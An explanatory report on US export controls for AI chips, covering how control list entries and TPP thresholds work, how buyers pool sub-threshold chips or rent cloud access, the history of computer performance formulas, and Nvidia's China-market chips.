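# Controlling Single Chips or Total Computing Power: Export Lists, Clusters and Cloud Access

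## How export lists work, and the two gaps that chip-by-chip control leaves

Export controls are laws that require a company to obtain a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. They usually work through a control list, a legal schedule that defines each item by technical parameters, such as a machine tool's accuracy or a computer's speed. An exporter checks a product's datasheet against the list to see whether the product needs a licence. Since October 2022 the United States has controlled the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from an American law firm, describes the long-term aim as limiting the computing power that companies based in China can obtain for frontier models.

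The list entries for these chips set thresholds for a single chip, which leaves two gaps. First, a buyer can take many chips that each fall below the threshold, or that officials approved separately, and network them into a cluster that can work on one task. Second, a company that may not import a chip can rent access to one in another country.

### What an entry contains and when it applies

The American list, the Commerce Control List, is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), issued by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*, the list has ten categories, each with the same five groups, and every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) that shows its category and group. In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment,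 assemblies and components. The 4 in 4A090, the entry for computers that contain such chips, stands for computers. The remaining digits normally indicate the reason for control. Numbers from 000 to 099 mark national security, but the reasons listed in 3A090 are regional stability and anti-terrorism.

Each entry has a heading, licence requirements, exceptions and a list of items. For most entries, the exporter notes the reason for control and looks up the destination in a grid called the Country Chart, where an X means that the shipment needs a licence unless an exception applies. The entry for AI chips uses its own set of destinations instead of the chart. Morrison Foerster reports that since November 2026 these have been three country groups plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers in those five countries. One of the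 groups is Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. A product that is subject to the regulations but fits no entry is labelled EAR99 and usually ships without a licence.

Licence requirements apply to events, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines three. An export is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. For example, shipping a server from California to a buyer in Singapore is an export. If the buyer resells the server and ships it to a firm in Malaysia, that shipment is a reexport. If the Malaysian firm then gives the server to a different operator, or switches it from weather forecasting to weapons design, that is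 an in-country transfer, even if the server stays where it is.

American-made goods remain subject to the regulations wherever they are. Certain foreign goods made with American technology or software are also subject to them, which matters because factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export (a "deemed export"), even though nothing has left the country. The definitions do not extend this rule to a foreign person who only uses a machine.

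### Four things a control can attach to

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The five facts do not include how many units are in the shipment or how many the buyer already owns.

That scheme includes three of the possible objects of control: the item, the end user and the end use. An item control works through the list, and its reach depends on the parameters in the entry and on the destination. An end-user control applies to a person or company, so a firm under a denial order may be unable to receive even ordinary goods. An end-use control requires a licence because of what an item will be used for, not because of its specifications alone. End-user and end-use controls apply by default to everything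 subject to the EAR, listed or not, so they are broader than a list entry. They are also harder to apply, because a datasheet gives a chip's specifications but not what a customer will do with it.

Quantity is the fourth object, and American export law does limit it, though mostly in minor provisions. Some entries exempt low-value shipments. In a teaching example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the exemption has a limit of $5,000, so an item worth $10,000 does not qualify. The entry for AI chips has no such exemption. In January 2026, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced a more ambitious quantity limit. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China and Macau. The applicant must certify, among other things, that total shipments of the product to those two destinations will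 not exceed 50 per cent of the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States.

That ceiling is a condition of licensing, not part of the item's definition. The hundred-thousandth chip of a model has the same classification on the list as the first.

### How the list measures a chip

The main parameter in 3A090 is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's arithmetic capacity. The full text, as reprinted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), gives the formula as

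TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate takes two numbers, multiplies them and adds the product to a running total, and it is the step that AI models repeat more than any other. The factor of 2 follows the industry's habit of counting that step as two operations. In practice, then, 2 × MacTOPS is often the figure that a manufacturer already prints on the datasheet.

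Multiplying a chip's speed by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. Many chips run twice as fast on numbers half as long, so raw speed alone would give such a chip two scores. With bit length included, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip's formats still produce different values, the highest one counts.

Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training large models, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip zeros in the data, but the regulation excludes that shortcut. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or about 2,370.

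These are the thresholds in the entry. Performance density, in the right-hand column, is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres. It is included to cover small chips that are powerful for their size.

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
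| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Chips that nobody designs or markets for data centres escape the entry altogether if their TPP is below 4,800, which spares most gaming hardware.

The H100's score is more than three times the first threshold. The H20 scores about 30 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its die is large enough to keep its density under 3.2, so no row covers it. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for H20 sales to China, but it did so by writing to Nvidia, not by adding a line to the entry.

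### Pooling: a limit on each chip does not limit the sum

A per-chip threshold in an export list entry limits the performance of each chip, but the entry doesn't limit the number of chips a buyer holds. If the threshold is T, a buyer with n chips that each score just under T has a total score of almost n × T.

Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,800 and its H20 has a TPP of 2,370, so seven H20s have an aggregate TPP (the sum of the chips' TPPs) of about 16,600, slightly more than one H100. Analysts often state such sums in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. One H20 is worth about 0.15 H100-equivalents, so a buyer would need about 67,000 H20s to match 10,000 H100s on paper.

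The TPP formula sums over the processing units on a chip but does not add separately packaged chips together. The entry for computers doesn't add them either. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in a note to 3A090 that the related classifications depend on whether the machine incorporates a chip that meets the 3A090 parameters. Eight H20s in one server, a common configuration, have a combined TPP of about 18,900, nearly four times the highest TPP threshold in the table, but no single chip in the server reaches that threshold.

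Licensing chip by chip can have the same result for listed hardware. An official who reviews applications one at a time may find each one acceptable and still approve a very large total, which is presumably why the January 2026 policy has its 50 per cent condition.

Total computing power matters because the resources an AI model needs depend mostly on how many operations it takes. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Working in a 16-bit format at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 2,000 H100s would finish in about 88 days. About 13,400 H20s would take the same time at the same efficiency. Serving the finished model takes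 roughly two operations per parameter for every token, so the number of people a company can serve also depends on its total computing power.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that training the most advanced models requires large clusters, and that leading developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade. Under this rule, officials would have weighed the quantity of computing power in each licence application. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

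Adding up TPP overstates what a pool of weaker chips can do, by an amount that depends on the work. Part of the error comes from the network, because when many chips train one model, each does a share of the calculation and then has to exchange results with the others before the next step can begin. Using more chips for the same total power means more traffic and more waiting, which is why the first American rules of 2022 also limited the speed of the links between chips. Another part comes from utilisation, the share of theoretical peak that a real job achieves. TPP is calculated at 100 per cent utilisation, while large training runs often reach between a third and a half.

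Suppose the single H100 runs at 40 per cent of its peak performance and the seven H20s, because of the extra coordination, run at 35 per cent. The H100 then delivers about 6,300 in TPP terms and the H20s about 5,800. Adding an eighth H20 puts the H20s ahead. The lower utilisation means a buyer needs more chips and must spend more on electricity, buildings and networking equipment, but it does not limit the total computing power the buyer can assemble.

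Adding up TPP can overstate or understate a cluster's capability because TPP doesn't account for memory. A chip can only calculate as fast as its memory supplies data, so when memory is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle and the sum is too high. But TPP understates how well the H20 produces a model's answers word by word. That job tends to depend more on memory than on arithmetic, and the H20 has faster memory than the H100 (about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35). The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore set two limits in its January 2026 policy, both still for single chips. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

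### Renting: the work crosses the border and the chip does not

Users can pool weak chips to get the computing power of stronger ones. They can also rent access to chips far above the threshold, even if the threshold itself has no flaws.

A company in Shanghai that cannot get a licence to import H100s could still train a model on them through a data-centre operator in Malaysia. Suppose the operator has lawfully bought several thousand H100s and sells infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means that customers rent processors, storage and networking over the internet and choose what to run. The Shanghai company opens an account, uploads its code and training data, and downloads a finished model some weeks later. Using chips over a network without possessing them is called remote access. The chips were exported once, to the operator in Malaysia, and have stayed there.

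If the same company had tried to buy the chips through a Malaysian subsidiary, it would have needed a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Chinese firms had been using foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in uncontrolled destinations, and rules issued in 2023 extended the licence requirement worldwide for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. That requirement depends on who receives the chips, so it doesn't apply to a company that only rents computing power.

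This gap follows from a position that the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces to an advisory opinion of January 2009. BIS concluded then that providing computational capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. Data centres could therefore serve customers in places where shipping the chips themselves would have required a licence.

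Renting also removes the practical obstacles to pooling chips. A company that builds a cluster out of H20s has to find the chips, the power and the building, and it has to accept all the inefficiency described above. A tenant gets H100s that the operator has already wired together, can add more by the hour, and can spread its orders over several providers, none of which needs to know about the others. In November 2026, BIS announced new controls with the stated purpose of preventing circumvention through remote computing in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule sets an aggregate threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents, for computing power provided to companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.

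## Formulas that added processors together in older computer controls

The U.S. control list limited aggregate computing power long before the November 2026 rule. For more than a decade, exporters rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), a single number that combined the speeds of a machine's processors. The regulation specified how much each extra processor added to the rating. Adjusted peak performance (APP), a simpler sum that is still in use, replaced CTP in 2006.

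Other governments adopted the same measures through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (40 in 2006) that agree on common control lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. Each member writes the agreed entries into its own law. The American entry for digital computers, 4A003, therefore has a Wassenaar counterpart, 4.A.3.

Under both formulas, exporters did not add together the performance of computers that a buyer connected with ordinary network equipment. In the 1990s, connecting computers this way became a cheap way to build a supercomputer.

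### How CTP worked

The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) set out the calculation in three steps. The exporter starts with each "computing element", typically an arithmetic unit inside a processor, and works out its rate R from the time it needs for an addition or a multiplication. The unit is millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Next comes an adjustment for word length (WL), the number of bits in the numbers that the element handles:

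TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

TP is the element's theoretical performance. The bracket equals 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers. The third step combines the elements, ranked from fastest to slowest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The fastest element counts in full. The contribution of each other element depends on its coefficient C, which reflects how the elements are connected.

If the elements share memory, so that all of them read and write the same store of data, every coefficient is 0.75. For example, a machine with eight processors that share memory, each with one computing element rated at 1,000 MTOPS, has a CTP of 1,000 + 7 × 750 = 6,250. That was just below the 2001 limit of 6,500 MTOPS in 4A003. A ninth processor would have raised the total to 7,000, over the limit, although each processor alone was far below it.

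When the elements have separate memories and exchange data over channels, the basic coefficient is 0.75 up to the 32nd element, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 beyond that. The exporter multiplies each element's coefficient by a link factor k, which is the combined data rate of the element's channels divided by 20 megabytes per second, capped at 1. The link factor does not apply to the second through twelfth elements if they are rated above 50 MTOPS.

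Suppose a manufacturer joins 100 processors, each rated at 200 MTOPS, with special hardware that gives each processor channels of 10 megabytes per second. The link factor is 0.5.

| Processors | Coefficient | Contribution in MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 200 |
| 2nd to 12th | 0.75 | 11 × 150 = 1,650 |
| 13th to 32nd | 0.75 × 0.5 | 20 × 75 = 1,500 |
| 33rd to 64th | 0.60 × 0.5 | 32 × 60 = 1,920 |
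| 65th to 100th | 0.45 × 0.5 | 36 × 45 = 1,620 |
| Total | | 6,890 |

A plain sum would be 20,000 MTOPS, so the formula counts about a third of this machine's nominal power, which still exceeds the limit of 6,500. With channels half as fast, the CTP would be 4,370, and with channels twice as fast, it would be 11,930. The falling coefficients crudely account for the time processors lose waiting for one another. They never reach zero, so a manufacturer who kept adding processors would eventually cross any threshold.

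### Ordinary networks did not count

Under a technical note to the formula, exporters were not to aggregate elements connected by local area networks, wide area networks, shared input/output devices or any link that worked through software. Aggregation was required only for elements that shared memory and were specially designed to work together, or for groups of processors joined by specially designed hardware.

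If a buyer put the same 100 processors into 100 workstations and connected them by Ethernet, the standard office network, each workstation would have a CTP of 200 and the cluster would have no rating. The exclusion depended on the kind of connection, not its speed. Gigabit Ethernet, which went on sale in the late 1990s, carries 125 megabytes per second, more than six times the rate at which the link factor reaches its maximum. Exporters still did not have to count it.

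The line was drawn there for a practical reason. A company that sells one workstation knows its speed but cannot know how many others the customer owns or will connect to it later. The maker of a parallel supercomputer, by contrast, designs the connections and ships the whole machine.

Sub-entry 4A003.c did cover some parts that a buyer might combine after delivery. It applied to electronic assemblies, such as processor boards, specially designed to raise performance by aggregation, if the combination would exceed the limit for a complete computer. Suppose a maker designed a board with a CTP of 3,000 MTOPS so that up to eight could share memory. The full set would score 3,000 + 7 × 2,250 = 18,750, which is over the limit, so 4A003.c would cover a single board shipped on its own. If the maker had designed the board for a product family that never held more than two, the maximum would be 5,250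 and the sub-entry would not apply.

The test under 4A003.c therefore depended on the largest machine the board was designed for, regardless of how many boards were in the shipment. An ordinary personal computer (PC) fell outside 4A003.c because it was not specially designed for aggregation. Another sub-entry, 4A003.g, covered equipment for connecting computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second, but a note excluded network access controllers, the category that includes ordinary network cards.

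### The argument over clusters

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study from Stanford University to help them decide how high to set the CTP threshold. In that study, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that controls on powerful computers make sense only if important security problems require such computers, countries of concern can use them for those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible.

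From these conditions they derived a range for the threshold. The lower bound was the performance of the most powerful computers that governments could not realistically control, estimated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected this bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They based the upper bound on military uses, many of which started at around 7,000 or 10,000 MTOPS.

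Goodman and colleagues treated controllability as a matter of degree. A computer is harder to control if it is small, cheap and widely sold, if dealers sell it, and if the owner can add processors without the manufacturer's help. Companies' estimates of the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand. In 1994 Silicon Graphics, an American workstation maker, sold a two-processor version of one machine for $128,000 and the 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A buyer could start with a small, unrestricted configuration of such a machine and later expand it unnoticed.

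Clusters were harder for regulators to control. Most consisted of ordinary workstations, commercial networks and free software that divided a job among the machines. None of these parts was easy to control, and a cluster was no easier to control than the easiest of them.

Even so, Goodman and colleagues advised against setting the threshold by what clusters could do. Networks then had data rates and delays 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a parallel supercomputer. Clusters did well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as image analysis, and poorly on weather prediction, where processors must keep exchanging results. They cited a simulation in which 256 workstations outperformed a 16-processor Cray supercomputer on a model of chemicals drifting over Los Angeles, but only with a much faster network and better file and messaging software. Their advice made sense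 for the hardware of 1995 but depended on networks staying slow. They recommended a separate study of networked systems and warned that a single measure like CTP did not suit them.

In January 1996 the government raised its thresholds, using this study as key evidence. Sales to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia now needed a licence only above 7,000 MTOPS, while sales to buyers who raised military or weapons-proliferation concerns needed one from 2,000. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

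*Export Controls* (1998), a report from the audit agency of the US Congress, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), criticised the basis for the change. GAO found that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable, had not estimated what tracking them would cost, and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them, although that assessment was part of its assignment. GAO also concluded that machines above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to China or Russia from foreign suppliers without restrictions. When GAO asked government agencies for cases in which a country of concern had illegally expanded an American computer, they had none.

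These criticisms of the case for decontrolling complete machines were fair. They were weaker as a response to the worry about clusters, because a buyer who can build a supercomputer from PCs does not need to buy one from a foreign supplier.

In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer judged hardware controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found plenty of important applications, but it was getting harder to find any that strongly met all three conditions. The Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) listed among the study's key findings that users could network smaller systems to solve large problems.

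The study also discussed a proposal to rate each computer at the highest performance to which its owner could expand it. This would have accounted for empty processor slots inside one machine, but not for a customer connecting several complete machines after delivery.

By the end of 2000, GAO had changed its mind about the controls. Its *Export Controls* (2000) called a system based on individual machines "ineffective" because countries of concern could link many uncontrolled computers. Builders had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS with readily available components, far above the licence threshold of 28,000 for China and Russia. An analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

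Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in many countries, including China and India, knew how to build clusters. Running them was harder because, without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move the data by hand. A cluster's theoretical speed was therefore an unreliable guide to how much useful work it would do, but the remaining obstacles were skill and labour, which hardware licences did not affect.

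Meanwhile, the president revised the controls five times between 1993 and August 2000, and the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 20,000 and then 28,000. Officials set the last figure slightly above the 26,000 MTOPS rating of an eight-processor computer that they expected to be widely available in early 2001. GAO objected that the president's reports to Congress discussed clustering but did not mention that clusters had already passed the new limits.

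An advisory committee to the Commerce Department had considered three replacements for CTP: counting processors, measuring power consumption and using a standard performance test. None would have solved the clustering problem. GAO also described a proposal to raise the limits to the level clusters could then achieve, 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS. That would have made the rules more consistent by ending control of everything below the new level.

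GAO also noted that no one was totalling the exports. Congress had ordered an assessment of the cumulative effect of licensed technology exports, but the order did not cover computers that needed no licence, which were the ones buyers could cluster. GAO recommended that the Defense Department determine what countermeasures were needed against military gains from both licensed and licence-free exports. The Commerce and Defense Departments disagreed, arguing that existing reviews and assessments were enough.

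According to LinuxSecurity's *US Government Throws in Towel on Computer Export Limits*, a summary of a press report, the Clinton administration substantially relaxed the limits in January 2001 after concluding that no effective controls on computer hardware would meet the challenges its review had identified. It also acknowledged that other countries could build powerful systems from networked machines.

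### Adjusted peak performance

By January 2006, when Fergusson briefed Congress in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), the definition of a high performance computer included clusters of widely available workstations or PCs. But the list still used CTP, which did not rate such clusters.

The new formula took effect that April, after the Wassenaar members had agreed on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gave several reasons for the change. CTP rated cheap systems made of mass-market processors the same as special-order supercomputers, which mattered more for national security. It also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to do very quickly for sound and video. Counting these could overstate a machine's value for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

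APP counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, the format that most scientific simulation used. The exporter takes each processor's peak rate R, multiplies it by a weight W and adds up the results:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The Bureau described the 0.3 as a rough approximation of how the two types compared over a range of applications. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion such operations per second after weighting.

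An ordinary processor of the time with a peak of 12 billion 64-bit operations per second contributed 0.0036 WT, so a machine needed 209 of them to exceed the first APP limit, 0.75 WT. Seventy vector processors of the same peak speed were enough. Unlike CTP, APP has no coefficient that declines as the machine grows, so the 209th processor adds as much as the first. Officials had considered formulas that included memory or connection speed, but all the alternatives were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. The Bureau of Industry and Security still published a 32-page guide to the simpler formula, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006).

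APP left clusters uncontrolled. Its technical notes kept the exclusion for local networks and software-based connections, and they require exporters to add up processors only when those processors share memory through hardware. The Bureau set the threshold at 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters of commodity computers had already appeared on the Top500 list of the world's fastest machines, which showed that comparable power was available abroad. Officials had in effect accepted that the export list could not control clusters and narrowed the entry to high-end proprietary machines.

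### What remains in force in 2026

The basic structure of 4A003 has survived, with APP in place of CTP. One sub-entry covers digital computers above an APP limit. Another, 4A003.c, still covers assemblies specially designed to aggregate processors so that their combined APP exceeds that limit, and Wassenaar's 4.A.3.c uses the same test. In February 2026 Intel was still publishing APP values for its processors so that customers could comply with export rules.

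The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the limit in 2011 to match a Wassenaar decision of December 2009, and the American rule that implemented the *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* raised it again.

These entries do little to stop anyone from pooling AI chips, because most AI work uses short numbers, which count towards TPP but not towards APP. Nvidia's H20 performs only about 1 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, which gives it an APP of roughly 0.3 WT. Two H20s together would have fallen below the 2006 limit. A cluster of thousands of H20s connected through a network and software still gets no APP rating.

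## Chip entries written to prevent pooling

When the United States began to control AI chips in October 2022, officials again faced buyers who could connect many machines. They still judged each chip individually, but added limits on features that make chips useful in large numbers. They first limited the speed of a chip's links to other chips, later its computing power per square millimetre, and then the speed of its memory.

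A limit on one chip's links can, in principle, limit a total. Chips that train a model together must exchange results after each round of calculation, and with common methods each chip sends roughly the same amount of data however large the group is. Suppose one chip alone would need 1,000 seconds for a round's arithmetic and the exchange takes 1 second. Then n chips need

time per round = 1,000/n + 1 seconds.

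A hundred chips take 11 seconds, a thousand take 2 and ten thousand take 1.1. Adding more chips can't bring the time below 1 second, and links half as fast would raise that floor to 2 seconds. Slow links therefore limit the useful size of a cluster even though nobody counts its chips.

That cap depends on the training method. A developer can reduce how much slow links delay training by doing more work in each round, compressing the results, or exchanging them while other calculations continue.

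### The link limit of October 2022

The first version of entry 3A090, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered only chips that met two conditions. A chip's arithmetic score had to reach 4,800, on a scale close to today's total processing performance (TPP). The chip also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, summed over all inputs and outputs in both directions, excluding traffic to ordinary working memory. The second condition included chips that were "programmable to have" that rate, so a manufacturer could not avoid it with a reversible software setting.

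The A100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip before the H100, met both conditions, with an arithmetic score of 4,992 and direct links to other chips that carry 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but links of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it added the H800, an H100 with the same score of about 15,800 but with links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 had more than three times the threshold performance, but it needed no licence under the entry because its links were too slow to meet the other condition.

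If all the traffic in the example above used those links, the cut from 900 to 400 would lengthen the exchange from 1 second to 2.25 seconds. Each round would then take 11 per cent longer with a hundred chips and 63 per cent longer with a thousand. The slowdown grows with the size of the cluster, as it should under a limit aimed at pooling.

In practice the penalty was smaller, because the fast links join only the chips inside one server, usually eight. Servers exchange data through network cards, at about 50 gigabytes per second per chip in a typical H800 cluster, and Nvidia did not have to slow that connection to get under the limit. In large clusters, the network between servers was already the slowest connection.

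DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processor cores on each chip to manage communication, limited how many servers each token could be sent to, and scheduled data transfers to overlap with calculation. They would have had to do some of this work with H100s too, since the network between servers would have been the same. V3 was competitive with leading models when DeepSeek released it in December 2024, so the link limit had made training harder but had not prevented it.

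### Performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link condition, citing public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of the first rule. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips the earlier entry did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did. A reply to a commenter in the same document states that the Bureau had retained the transfer rate, but the new entry has no such limit.

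After the link condition was removed, the A800 and H800 were on the list because of their arithmetic performance alone. But a TPP threshold of 4,800 would still have let a manufacturer split a powerful chip into several small ones, so the Bureau added a performance density criterion to prevent "the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

The die area in the density formula includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that modern factories produce. A designer therefore cannot lower the density by adding memory or cheap silicon from an older process.

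The H100 has a TPP of 15,800 and a die of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. A data-centre chip built with the same technology and at the same density, but with a TPP of only 2,000, would need about 103 square millimetres. Its TPP would be less than half of 4,800, but paragraph a.2 would still cover it because its density is far above 5.92. To avoid the paragraphs on less dense chips as well, the manufacturer would have to spread the 2,000 TPP over more than 2,000 / 3.2 = 625 square millimetres, about six times as much silicon.

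A buyer could still match an H100 with eight of the larger chips, but they would contain more than 5,000 square millimetres of silicon instead of 814. The extra silicon makes pooling more expensive, but the performance density limit does not cap the total computing power a buyer can assemble.

The entry has no density test below a TPP of 1,600, so it doesn't cover a chip scoring 1,599, whatever the chip's size. Ten such chips match one H100 on paper. If the entry had used only the 4,800 threshold, four chips just under that threshold would have matched an H100.

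Designers could also avoid the controls by keeping a chip's score just below 2,400. Above that score, a data-centre chip is uncontrolled only if its density is under 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Standard chipmaking equipment cannot print a single die much larger than about 850 square millimetres. Just below 2,400, about 750 square millimetres is enough. Nvidia's H20 is close to both limits, with a score just under 2,400 and a die of 814 square millimetres. Nvidia designed two smaller chips for China at the same time, the L20 and the L2, and each falls just below a different threshold.

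| Chip | TPP | Direct links, gigabytes per second | Performance density | Position under the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | On the list since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | On the list since 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | On the list since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | On the list since 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | Below the thresholds |
| L20 | 1,910 | None | 3.1 | Below the thresholds |
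| L2 | 1,540 | None | 5.2 | Below the thresholds |

### The H20 and the return of bandwidth

Once the link condition was gone, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second. Relative to its arithmetic speed, the H20 has about 15 times the link speed of the H800. Its memory is also faster than the H100's. The 2023 entry reduced the arithmetic speed of each chip Nvidia could freely sell to China, but it also allowed a chip that was easier to use in groups.

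Chinese companies at first showed little interest in Nvidia's export models, heise reported, but in early 2025 they ordered more H20s to run DeepSeek's models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argued that Chinese firms were probably pooling the chips already. According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, the institute wrote that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. In the institute's judgment, which is not a government finding, this very likely breached a separate American rule on supercomputers.

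On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence for export to China and the other D:5 countries, or to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the requirement also covers any other chip that achieves the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also applied to the MI308, made by Nvidia's competitor AMD.

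The 2025 test has no arithmetic threshold. It returned to the idea behind the 2022 limit, that fast connections make a chip valuable in a group, and added memory. It also closed the loophole that let the A800 escape in 2022, when a chip was controlled only if it met both conditions. Now either fast memory or fast links can be enough. But the new test is less clear. An exporter can compare a chip with the H20's datasheet, but cannot tell from the phrase "combination thereof" how far slower memory would offset faster links.

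The government agreed to allow some sales that summer and issued licences in August 2025. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October. Since January 2026 officials have reviewed licence applications for chips in this class case by case.

In November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. The Hopper generation includes the H20 and the much more powerful H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

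### Gaming chips

Graphics chips for video games do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, and millions of people buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded chips that have a total processing performance below 4,800 and are not for data centres, so that the density thresholds would not cover more and more consumer hardware as chips improved.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, its fastest gaming card in 2023, has a TPP of about 5,300, so it was too powerful for the exclusion. Nvidia then sold a version in China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. Its successor, the RTX 5090 D, also has a TPP just under 4,800.

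The 4090 D uses the same 609-square-millimetre die design as the L20 data-centre chip. Its performance density is about 7.7, so paragraph a.2 would cover it if Nvidia marketed it for data centres. Because it is marketed for gaming, it can have about two and a half times the L20's TPP without being covered by that paragraph.

Four 4090 Ds have a higher total TPP than one H100, but they are much harder to combine because each has only 24 gigabytes of memory and no direct links to the others. They must exchange data through the host computer at about 64 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. That matters less for running smaller models, where each card can work alone. Workshops in China have also moved 4090 processors onto new boards with twice the memory and coolers that fit servers. The exclusion depends on what the manufacturer designs and advertises the chip for, not on how the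 buyer uses it. In 2023 the Bureau asked the public for a more specific definition of a chip that is not for data centres, but its 2025 text kept the same wording.

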